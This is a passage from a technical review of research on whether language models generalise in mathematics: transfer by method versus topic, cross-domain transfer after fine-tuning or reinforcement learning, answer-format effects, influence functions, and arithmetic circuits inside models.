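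Combining skills was harder. In one test, training raised the model's accuracy on problems about rotated polygons by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But even when the model had learned two skills well, it usually improved little or not at all on problems that required both. It made no progress on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots. Accuracy rose most for two other pairs of skills, by 7.5 and 15 points, and the gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one of the skills with a related one.

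When a problem needed a new method, accuracy often stayed at zero. In one group it rose by 10 points, but only because the familiar method still worked on the simplest problems. For problems about matrix rank, the number of independent rows in a table of numbers, training raised accuracy on the familiar kind by 56 points but lowered accuracy on the kind that needed another method by 30 points, from about 70%. Since the model could solve most of the second kind before training, the training seems to have made it stick to the method it had practiced.

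Researchers could check whether the problems that need a new method are just harder by training another copy of the model on that method and seeing whether it does as well on them as on the familiar problems. The training may also contribute to the poor performance, since 1,000 problems that can all be solved with one method don't train the model to find another.

Sun and colleagues also tested four leading reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, without further training. These models solved nearly all of the simplest problems, but their accuracy fell to zero or close to it as the problems grew. When DeepSeek-R1 got matrix rank problems wrong, explicit calculation made up about 65% of its chain of thought on the smallest matrices and less than 40% on larger ones, where guesses about the answer took up more of it. The calculations it wrote down were, if anything,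 more often correct on the larger matrices, so arithmetic errors were not the main cause of its failures. At least part of the failure came from the model not carrying out a procedure it could have followed. These models are now well over a year old, so the sizes at which they failed are weak evidence of where current models would fail.

### The same topic or the same method?

In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on problems that use the same method but come from another topic might prepare it better for a topic such as probability than training it on that topic.

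They paired each of two topics, probability and combinatorics, with each of two methods, finding an invariant and double counting. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same while other things change. Double counting means counting the same collection in two ways and comparing the results. The problems below are simple illustrations, not items from the dataset.

| | Probability | Combinatorics |
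|---|---|---|
| Invariant | A player with $3 bets $1 on each flip of a fair coin and stops at $0 or $10. What is the chance of reaching $10? The expected amount stays at $3, so the chance is 3/10. | The numbers 1 to 10 are on a board. Each move replaces two of them with their difference. Is the last number odd or even? The sum starts at 55 and stays odd, so the last number is odd. |
| Double counting | Ten teams each play every other team once. What is the chance that a random game includes team A? The 45 games have 90 places for teams, so each team plays 9 games and the chance is 9/45, or 1/5. | Twelve students join three clubs each, and every club has four members. How many clubs are there? There are 36 memberships, so there are 9 clubs. |

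Goudarzi and colleagues compared training a model on problems that share the target problems' method with training it on problems that share their topic. When the target was probability problems that use an invariant, they trained one copy of the model on combinatorics problems that use an invariant and another on probability problems that use double counting, then gave both copies the same test. They repeated this with each of the four combinations of topic and method as the target.

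This rotation removes an important source of bias. One cell might simply contain better training problems than the others and help with every target. Write PI for the benefit of training on probability with invariants, CD for combinatorics with double counting, and so on. If this benefit is the same for every target, the four comparisons of method against topic add up to

(CI − PD) + (CD − PI) + (PI − CD) + (PD − CI) = 0

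Each cell counts once in favor of method and once in favor of topic, so a generally better cell can't produce an overall advantage for either.

Goudarzi and colleagues used the language model gpt-oss-120b to write 500 problems for each cell. They kept a problem only if three other models agreed on the method used in its solutions. They then fine-tuned five small pretrained models on 450 problems from one cell at a time. The table gives each model's accuracy averaged over the four targets. The last column shows the advantage of method over topic in a second experiment.

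| Model | Before training | Same topic, other method | Same method, other topic | Advantage of method | Advantage in second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 16.2 points | 15.7 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0% | 4.9% | 15.3% | 10.5 points | 16.0 points |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 2.0% | 9.1% | 19.3% | 10.2 points | 14.6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 1.7% | 4.1% | 13.2% | 9.1 points | 12.0 points |
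| Gemma 3 4B | 0.8% | 3.6% | 11.7% | 8.2 points | 13.0 points |

Training on the same method beat training on the same topic by 10.8 points on average. The second experiment crossed number theory and geometry with two other methods. One was counting the complement, which means counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them from the total. The other was the pigeonhole principle, by which at least two of any 13 people must share a birth month. In that experiment, training on the same method had an average advantage of 14.3 points. It did better than training on the same topic in all 40 combinations of model and target across the two experiments.

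In a smaller test, increasing the number of training problems that used the same method from 150 to 450 raised the average gain over the untrained model from 9.7 to 13.3 points. When the training problems covered the same topic but used the other method, the gain stayed at about 2 points. For Qwen3-4B, training on the same topic with the other method lowered accuracy, as training on one method had done for matrix rank in *OMEGA*.

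Four of the five models could solve almost none of the problems at first, so part of their gain probably came from learning how to lay out a solution and state an answer. Learning this shouldn't favor method over topic, since the same process produced all the cells.

The wording of the questions doesn't explain the advantage for method either. By two measures, problems that shared the target's topic were more similar to it than problems that shared its method, slightly in the first experiment and by a large margin in the second. The one exception in the first experiment was combinatorics problems with invariants, where the most similar question outside the cell shared the method more often than the topic (53% against 47%). This target also showed the largest advantage for method, 19.5 points. But for probability problems with invariants, the most similar question usually shared the topic,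 and the advantage for method was still 12 points.

These measures compared only the questions, but the models also learned from worked solutions, all written by one language model. That model may have used much the same steps and phrases whenever it applied a given method, so the trained models could have learned a standard way of writing out an invariant argument instead of a general understanding of invariants. Training on solutions written by many different people would test this better. Either way, what the models learned worked in another topic, so it was more than a set of facts about probability or combinatorics.

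### Which kinds of unfamiliarity hurt?

Taken together, these experiments suggest that a new topic, setting or place does little harm if the model knows the basic terms and the old method still works. A model that had learned about shortest routes on one map could find them on another, and models that had learned invariant arguments in one topic could use them in a different one. This counts against the view that skill carries over poorly between branches of mathematics, at least when the branches share methods. (Whether it carries over to domains outside mathematics is a separate question.)

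Longer problems, new combinations of skills and new methods hurt performance more. Length seems the easiest of these to overcome, since training on slightly longer problems helped with both word problems and routes. Combining skills seems to require training on many combinations, which neither the letter strings nor the separate exercises in *OMEGA* provided. Models did worst on problems that needed a new method, and training on an old method sometimes lowered their performance further.

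These changes are also the most likely to make a problem harder for anyone, so part of the drop in performance may come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. This objection applies less to the comparison between method and topic, because both copies of a model took the same test. That comparison is the clearest evidence here that the choice of training data caused a difference in performance.

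It also suggests that a problem's branch of mathematics is a poor guide to how well the training data prepared a model to solve it. A model trained on very little topology may still solve a topology problem if a common method works, and it may fail on a problem in elementary number theory that needs a rare one. To test whether scarce data explains the gaps in performance between branches, researchers should count how often each method appears in the training data as well as how much text covers each subject.

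## Does training on mathematics improve other kinds of reasoning?

Developers often train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers. They hope this training will also help with programming, science, logic puzzles and planning. If it doesn't, a high score on competition mathematics is poor evidence that a model can reason well about anything else.

### The argument from narrow proficiency

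One argument that models have only a narrow skill runs as follows:

1. Models do very well on tasks that are common in their training data, such as competition mathematics.
2. Some tasks that are rare in the training data need similar reasoning.
3. Models do much worse on those rarer tasks.
4. Therefore, the skill that models show in mathematics is not a general ability to reason.

Hassid and colleagues suggest that each new ability requires another costly round of training. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Breaking Barriers* that gains from reinforcement learning mostly stay within the domains that the training covered.

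*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026; SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) argues that the poor transfer in some well-known experiments depends on how the researchers ran them. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found that training models only on programming problems could improve their mathematics, and vice versa.

The second and third premises are easy to get wrong. A mathematician who can't read Hungarian would fail a logic exam in Hungarian, but only for lack of vocabulary. If the mathematician solved every problem but wrote the answers in the wrong column, a grading machine would give a zero. Neither result would show that the mathematician reasons badly outside mathematics.

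### Two ways of training on the same problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open reasoning models with the base models they came from. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (such as science and planning) and four that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). For each group of tests, they averaged the relative gains:

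ΔR = average of (new score − base score) / base score

Like the transfer index for languages, their transferability index compares relative gains:

index = 100 × ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics)

A negative index means the model improved at mathematics but got worse elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than models fine-tuned on worked solutions, which often had negative indices on the tests that need little reasoning.

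Those models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one using correct solutions written by a larger model and another using reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The table shows the copies' accuracy on nine of the twelve tests.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
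|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
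| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning raised every score. Fine-tuning helped about as much with mathematics but lowered five of the seven other scores.

The index is a poor summary here because the planning test dominates it. The base model scored so low on planning that its relative gain was more than 500% with either method. The paper reports indices for other reasoning of 69 for fine-tuning and 80 for reinforcement learning, but recalculating them from its scores gives about 86 and 84. Without the planning test, the indices are about 0 for fine-tuning and 15 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still has the higher index, but its average relative gain on the other three reasoning tests was only about a seventh of its gain in mathematics.

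Huan and colleagues think that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. When they asked for a resignation email to a boss, fine-tuning had changed the ranking of 158 tokens in the reply, including many uses of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which suit a long calculation better than an email. Reinforcement learning had changed only 14. This makes sense, because a model that learns from its own attempts keeps much of its own style, while fine-tuning teaches it to copy another model's.

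Other researchers doubt that fine-tuning must transfer badly. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning when the training data are suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* notes that Huan and colleagues trained fairly briefly, and that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it gains new ones.

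That distinction matters for the argument from narrow proficiency. The fall from 69% to 42% on following instructions shows that fine-tuning did harm, but a model could have a fairly general skill and lose some of it to careless training. Reinforcement learning often brings only small benefits outside mathematics. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning preserves a better balance of skills than fine-tuning does, but with limited gains outside mathematics. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that small models kept or slightly improved their general reasoning and programming scores after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

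### Models trained on mathematics or programming alone

Hassid and colleagues found the most extreme failure of transfer. They fine-tuned models of four sizes on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, using only mathematics or only programming, then tested each model on the other domain. The programming models scored at most 0.1% on MATH-500, and the mathematics models scored at most 0.4% on LiveCodeBench. Models with full pretraining did almost as badly as models with none.

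This is unsurprising for the models without pretraining because, as with the Hungarian exam, they lacked more than reasoning ability. They had learned language from only one kind of problem, so a model trained on programming had little chance to learn how a geometry question is worded or how to present its answer.

The results for the pretrained models are more puzzling, because these models could do some mathematics before they were trained on programming. The 14-billion-parameter base model scored 56.5% on MATH-500 when the scoring program searched its whole output for an answer, and 13.6% when only answers in the requested format counted. After training on programming, it scored 0.1% under the stricter method. Hassid and colleagues report the lenient score only for the base models, so the trained model may have lost its ability to do mathematics, or it may have answered in the wrong format,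 perhaps by writing a Python program. Scoring its outputs leniently would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Hassid and colleagues conclude that fitting a model to one domain is not enough for general reasoning, and their results support this, at least for fine-tuning. They note that developers usually train on several domains together, but they did not test this.

### Learning mathematics from a teacher while practicing programming

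In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. Li, Kong and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities serve as feedback on every token:

feedback = log P(token, teacher) − log P(token, student)

The student and the teacher each compute a word's probability from the problem and everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student writes "check", to which it gave a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives 0.3. The feedback is log(0.3/0.1), or about 1.1, so training makes the word more likely. If the teacher gives the word a lower probability than the student did, training makes it less likely. The method does not check whether the final answer is correct.

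Student models trained only on programming or science problems improved at mathematics and approached their teacher's level. Those trained only on mathematics problems also improved at programming. This transfer worked well mainly when the teacher and student had a common origin, for example when the teacher was a further-trained version of the student. With an unrelated teacher, training on mathematics improved programming much less than training on programming did.

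The student models seem to have learned the teacher model's general way of reasoning more than anything specific to the training problems. Training on problems the teacher never solved worked as well as training on problems it always solved. One teacher that specialized in mathematics was worse at science than its student, and the student's science score fell whether it trained on science or mathematics problems.

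These results are compatible with the near-zero scores in the fine-tuning experiment. The students in the distillation experiment already knew a lot of mathematics, and a teacher that was better at it gave feedback on everything they wrote, so they didn't learn mathematics from programming problems alone. A student can copy a habit such as checking each step from a programming answer and then use it to solve an equation. The fine-tuned models were trained only on written solutions from one domain, with nothing to encourage better work in the other.

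The amount of training also differed greatly. Hassid and colleagues used 100 billion tokens of text written by other models, while each distillation run used at most 25,600 problems, with the student writing four answers to each. The shorter training probably left more of the student's earlier abilities intact.

The distillation study is therefore weak evidence that programming teaches mathematics, but better evidence that mathematics can help with programming. Developers had made Polaris-7B, the larger student's related teacher, by training that same student model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The student then improved at programming by learning from Polaris-7B on mathematics problems. Neither step focused on programming, so the extra mathematics seems to have caused the gain.

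### Which domains help which?

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer among four domains. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train each copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one domain, then tested it on all four. One domain was knights and knaves, logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If A says "B and I are both knaves", A can't be a knight, because the statement would then be false. So A is a knave, the statement is false, and B must be a knight. Another domain contained 36 other types of puzzle. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

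| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Knights and knaves test | Other puzzles test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any of the domains helped with mathematics, but training on mathematics helped little with puzzles. Skill at one kind of puzzle also transferred poorly to other kinds. The model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles solved 98% of them but only 6% of the other puzzles.

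Three studies from 2025 also trained models by reinforcement learning on one domain at a time. Li, Pan and colleagues, in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, studied mathematics, programming and puzzles. Cheng, Hao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, studied six domains, including "simulation", in which a model works out what a program does without running it, and questions about tables. Hu and colleagues compared mathematics and programming with questions that rely on knowledge of fields such as law, finance and medicine.

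| Study | Starting models | Clear gains from other domains | Little gain, or a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Mathematics to puzzles; puzzles to mathematics | Mathematics to programming |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Mathematics, programming and science gained from training elsewhere | Logic puzzles, simulation and tables needed training of their own |
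| Hu and colleagues | A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters | Mathematics to programming; knowledge questions to mathematics | Mathematics or programming to knowledge questions |

Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both suggest that pretraining explains why models improve so easily in some domains. Pretraining data includes a lot of mathematics, so almost any later training in reasoning may help models use it. The data probably includes far fewer logic puzzles, so models have to train on puzzles to learn how to solve them. This would support the first premise of the argument from narrow proficiency, but neither group measured how much text on each domain the pretraining data contained.

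The mathematics column in the table of gains is good evidence for part of this explanation. Training on knights and knaves puzzles, which contain no algebra or geometry, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The model must already have had most of the mathematics it needed. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar result with ordinary chat requests. Reinforcement learning on those requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

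The difficulty of a test may also affect how much transfer it shows. Cheng and colleagues found that training in other domains raised scores on easier mathematics tests much more than on AIME, and raised them least on the tests where models started with the lowest scores. A domain could therefore seem to benefit little from transfer because its test is hard, even if the models' training data covered it well.

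Whether training on one domain helps another can depend on the mixture and order of training. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. The score rose to 40.8% when the model was trained on mathematics first, but fell to 25.4% when it was trained on mathematics afterward. Cheng and colleagues found that training on all six domains together worked about as well as training on each one separately, and sometimes better. If training on a single domain lowers scores in another, that doesn't mean the two skills conflict. The drop may also not occur in commercial models, which are trained on many domains.

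### How much of the change is only a matter of format?

A model can fail a test because it presents its answers badly. Li, Pan and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on knights and knaves puzzles and then tested it on MATH-500 with different instructions. The model's knowledge of mathematics was the same each time, but it scored 73.2% with the instructions used in training and 1.8% with the standard Qwen instructions.

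Format may also explain why training on mathematics seemed to hurt the model's programming in that study. After training on competition mathematics, the base model's score rose from 70% to 82% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but fell from 65% to 39% on MBPP, another such set. A real loss of programming skill should have lowered both scores.

Scores below random guessing are another warning sign. The science test that Yang and colleagues used has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%. Their models started at about 10%, and training on mathematics raised the score only to 19.6%. Much of this gain may have come from the models giving usable answers more often, rather than getting better at science. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so the 2.3% that Huan and colleagues found after fine-tuning can't simply mean that the model had become bad at spotting invented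 facts.

The same problem affects a seemingly excellent example of narrow proficiency. Cheng and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which its developers had trained mainly on mathematics. It scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 but only 0.5% on zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to work out, for instance, who lives in which house. A model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains scored 45.2% on the puzzles. However, the scoring gave partial credit, and randomly assigning five people to five houses would get one in five right on average. A score of 0.5% therefore suggests that the mathematics model rarely gave an answer that the scoring program could read.

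*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) roughly separates gains in skill from gains in following the answer format. It describes a model that was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then tested on MATH-500, with no problems from that test in its training data. Fine-tuning raised its score from 13% to 55%, partly because the base model had not followed the required answer format. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%. The paper counts only this second gain as transfer, so comparing the first and last scores would have greatly exaggerated the amount of transfer.

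Format doesn't fully explain these results. Cheng and colleagues trained models until scores stopped rising, so they had time to learn to follow the instructions, and found the same pattern in a larger model that followed instructions better from the start. Following some instructions is also part of the task. In the game Countdown, a player must reach a target using each given number exactly once, as in (8 − 4) × (7 − 1) = 24. Li, Pan and colleagues found that training on competition mathematics left their base model at 0.04% on this game, while training on the game itself raised the score to 77%. The arithmetic is easy, but before training, the base model often broke the rule to use each number once.

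### Do the tasks really need the same reasoning?

Hu and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second premise. They argue that mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, while legal or medical questions need background knowledge and judgment about incomplete information. When they trained a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, it improved at mathematics and programming but got worse at questions that need background knowledge. If those questions need a different kind of reasoning, the result doesn't show that the model's mathematical reasoning is narrow. The model may also have lacked facts that mathematics training doesn't teach.

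However, the type of reasoning doesn't explain all their results. Training on knowledge questions improved the model's mathematics but made it worse at knowledge questions. This fits better with the idea that models improve easily at mathematics because they have already been trained on so much of it. The losses weren't universal either. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model, its average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points.

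Researchers would be reasoning in a circle if they judged two tasks similar by whether skill carries over between them, because no failure of transfer could then count against general ability. They need to judge similarity beforehand, for example by comparing the steps in correct solutions. To separate reasoning from knowledge, they could also include the relevant law or medical facts in the question and test whether training on mathematics then helps.

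Knights and knaves puzzles are a fairer test than law because their rules fit in a sentence and the solver needs almost no other facts. The basic method, assuming something and looking for a contradiction, is also common in mathematics. Yet training on mathematics raised the score only from 21% to 30% in the study by Yang and colleagues, and from 18% to 27% in the study by Li, Pan and colleagues. Training on the puzzles themselves raised it above 90% in both. This gap is the best support here for the argument from narrow proficiency, although some of it may come from learning the expected form of the answer.

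Even this result doesn't fully support the argument's last step. It suggests that training on mathematics alone doesn't make small models good at logic puzzles, but not that their mathematical skill is useless there. It also doesn't show how well a model reasons after training on many domains. To test that, researchers would have to leave one domain out of a varied mixture and see whether the model improves at it anyway. Cheng and colleagues partly tested this by including two tests from outside their six domains. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 34.3% on LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks, compared with about 28% to 29% for two models trained mainly on mathematics. It scored 55.5% on following instructions, almost the same as the better of those two. Their smaller model didn't lead on either test.

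## Do models use stored answers or general procedures when they solve a problem?

A model can recall a correct answer or calculate it, and its score is the same either way. To tell which it did, researchers trace the answer back to training documents or examine the model's internal calculations.

### Which training documents affect an answer?

The surest way to measure what a document contributed is to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training document had slightly more or less weight. For a document d and an answer a,

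influence = −∇log P(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L(d) measures how badly the model predicts the document, and ∇L(d) shows how that would change with each parameter. H measures how strongly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place, so −H⁻¹∇L(d) estimates how the parameters would move if the document had more weight in training. Multiplying by ∇log P(a) gives the resulting change in the log-probability of the answer. A score of 1 means the answer would become about 2.7 times as likely.

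The same idea works for a "model" that only stores the average of ten numbers. Suppose the average is 50 and one of the numbers is 90. The estimated effect of removing it is −(90 − 50)/10, or −4. Removing it actually lowers the average to about 45.6, a change of about −4.4. The estimate is close but not exact, and estimating the effect for a language model requires many further approximations.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied influence functions to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was about the height of the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved finding the slope of a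 line through two points, solving simple equations, or doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. The answer to a factual question appeared there 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though they also counted answers whose steps were spread over several documents.

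The documents that most influenced the models' reasoning often showed a method. For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or code. One was a short program that divides y₂ − y₁ by x₂ − x₁. That formula gives the slope between (2, 3) and (5, 12) as 9/3, or 3, even if no document mentions those two points. A document also tended to have a similar influence on all questions that needed the same method, whatever their numbers.

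The model's ability to calculate slopes can therefore depend on its training data even if the data doesn't contain the answers. But a document's influence on one kind of reasoning question mostly didn't correlate with its influence on another kind. The results are evidence that the model has methods that work for any numbers within a task, but not that it has one general ability to reason.

The absence of answers from the top-ranked documents is stronger evidence against the use of stored answers for arithmetic than for slopes and equations. Ruis and colleagues found solution steps elsewhere in the sample for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so those documents could have ranked highly but didn't. For slopes and equations, they found only three such steps, so the answers had little chance of appearing among the top documents.

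The sample also covers only part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues concede that the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, but think this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. As a check, they tried questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and the shared pattern of influence mostly disappeared. Some of the pattern did seem to come from how the steps were laid out. They left out the influence of fine-tuning, and they accept that a model can recall answers from contaminated data.

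### Do the estimates match real retraining?

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested a related method by retraining small models with 86 million or 152 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The larger model still solved all 200 test problems of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying by 3 to get 156. It could not have copied a worked solution, because its training data contained none in that order. The letter-string models of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, failed on new pairs of known operations.

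To check the influence scores, Lee and colleagues removed blocks of training text, retrained the models and compared the results with the predictions. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was only about 0.2 for the smaller model's whole training run, but between 0.86 and 0.99 for stretches of 100 training steps in the larger model. The ranking of individual blocks changed in new training runs, but the kinds of text that mattered stayed much the same.

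This suggests that the conclusions Ruis and colleagues drew about kinds of documents deserve more trust than their score for any single document. It doesn't refute their findings, which relied on a different approximation.

Lee and colleagues got more direct evidence by removing all text of one kind from the training data. They took the larger model at the point in training when it could solve 17 of the 200 problems, then continued its training without that text.

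| Text removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Solutions described in words | 144 |
| Solutions written as code | 139 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The model depended on the worked examples, although none of them showed the order of operations in the test. Part of this dependence may come from format, because the examples were laid out like the test problems.

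Training on methods may also help with a wider range of tasks. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that starting a model's training with abstract procedures improved its later performance on ordinary language, code and informal mathematics.

### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

A language model contains layers of units called neurons, each of which produces a number when the model reads a text. A circuit is a small set of connected components that does the calculation for a particular task. Researchers find circuits by switching components off, or by replacing their activity with that from another question, and checking whether the answer changes.

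*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for the circuits that four models, including two versions of Llama 3, use for arithmetic. In the 8-billion-parameter version, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of its correct answers. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. For example, one neuron that is active for 226 − 68 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range.

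Many weak rules can together single out one answer. Suppose a second neuron favors numbers that end in 8, and a third favors numbers that leave 2 when divided by 3. Each rule allows many answers, but only 158 satisfies all three.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on other problems. Problems that the model got wrong also had plenty of matching rules, but together those rules supported the right answer slightly less than on problems it got right. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers.

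These rules are much more general than stored sums, since each one applies to many pairs of numbers, but they are less reliable than the method children learn in school. However, Llama 3 represents any number below 1,000 as a single token, which makes working digit by digit awkward. A model that represents each digit separately might calculate differently. The study didn't test whether the rules work better for common numbers. If they do, that would help explain why GPT-J, another of the four models, was more accurate on numbers that occurred often in its training data.

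### One way of adding for numbers, months and hours

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, later found a more orderly method in the same kind of model. They found that GPT-J and two other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters represent a number partly as positions on several dials, which return to their starting points after 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. When a model adds 4 to 18, the ten-step dial turns from 8 to 2 and the hundred-step dial turns from 18 to 22. The answer is the number that matches the positions of all the dials. This explains addition well, but multiplication and division less fully.

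Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 uses a mechanism of this kind for more than plain sums. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model gave the matching month about as often as it normally solves such questions. Copying activity from the month question into an addition problem usually produced the sum, 14, or sometimes 114.

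The same 28 neurons in one layer helped to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. In 63% of its failures on questions such as which month is twenty months after October, the model had worked out the right sum but did not convert it to the right month. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a small model similarly used one addition circuit for both constants and variables.

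The two accounts of arithmetic partly describe the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 2 or 7 looks like a crude rule when studied alone, but it could also be part of a circular representation of the sum modulo 5. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes this point about Llama's addition circuit, whose parts are individually ambiguous but together determine the answer. Nikankin and colleagues, however, regard such repeating patterns as only one part of a more complex mechanism.

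A model may use the same mechanism for many arithmetic problems but different mechanisms for other kinds of reasoning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights that were most involved in reciting memorized text. This also harmed arithmetic and factual recall, but largely spared logical reasoning. They suggest that arithmetic relies on specialized machinery, whether or not the model has memorized the particular sums. Such machinery can still handle new sums.

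### The same sum in digits and in words

Even if a model has a general procedure for solving problems in one format, it may not use that procedure in another. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters the same sums in digits and in number words in three languages.

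They paired each sum with a version that had the opposite signs, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the model's two answers. The top 1% of neurons for sums in digits formed the "numeric circuit". They measured its overlap with the top 1% for each language as

overlap = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
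|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means the two sets share about a quarter of their neurons, and 0.069 means about an eighth. Chance would give about 1%. Thirteen models are too few to estimate correlations precisely, and better models might have both more overlap and higher accuracy for some other reason.

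Comparing problems within one model avoids that objection, though longer sums might still lower both accuracy and use of the numeric circuit. Models generally relied more on the circuit for problems they solved than for those they got wrong, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English. They almost always failed when they hardly used it. Heavy use went with more success, but models still often failed, so the method predicts failure more reliably than success. The circuit seems necessary but not sufficient, since a model could misread a number word and then add correctly, or make a mistake when writing out the result.

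Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tried to repair failures in which a Llama model solves a problem in one format but not in another. They found neurons that the models used for symbols, Python code and word problems alike, and copied the activity of these neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come mostly from a shared circuit in the wrong state, not from separate circuits. But they copied activity from late layers, where the model has largely worked out the answer, so the copying may simply have supplied the answer.

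Neither study measured how much arithmetic in each format the models had seen in training. Number words may engage the circuit less because the models saw little arithmetic written that way, but these experiments don't test that explanation.

### Extending the methods to reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models that answer simple sums without a chain of thought. Anthropic has traced circuits in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the tasks were simple too. None of these studies explains how a reasoning model finds a long proof.

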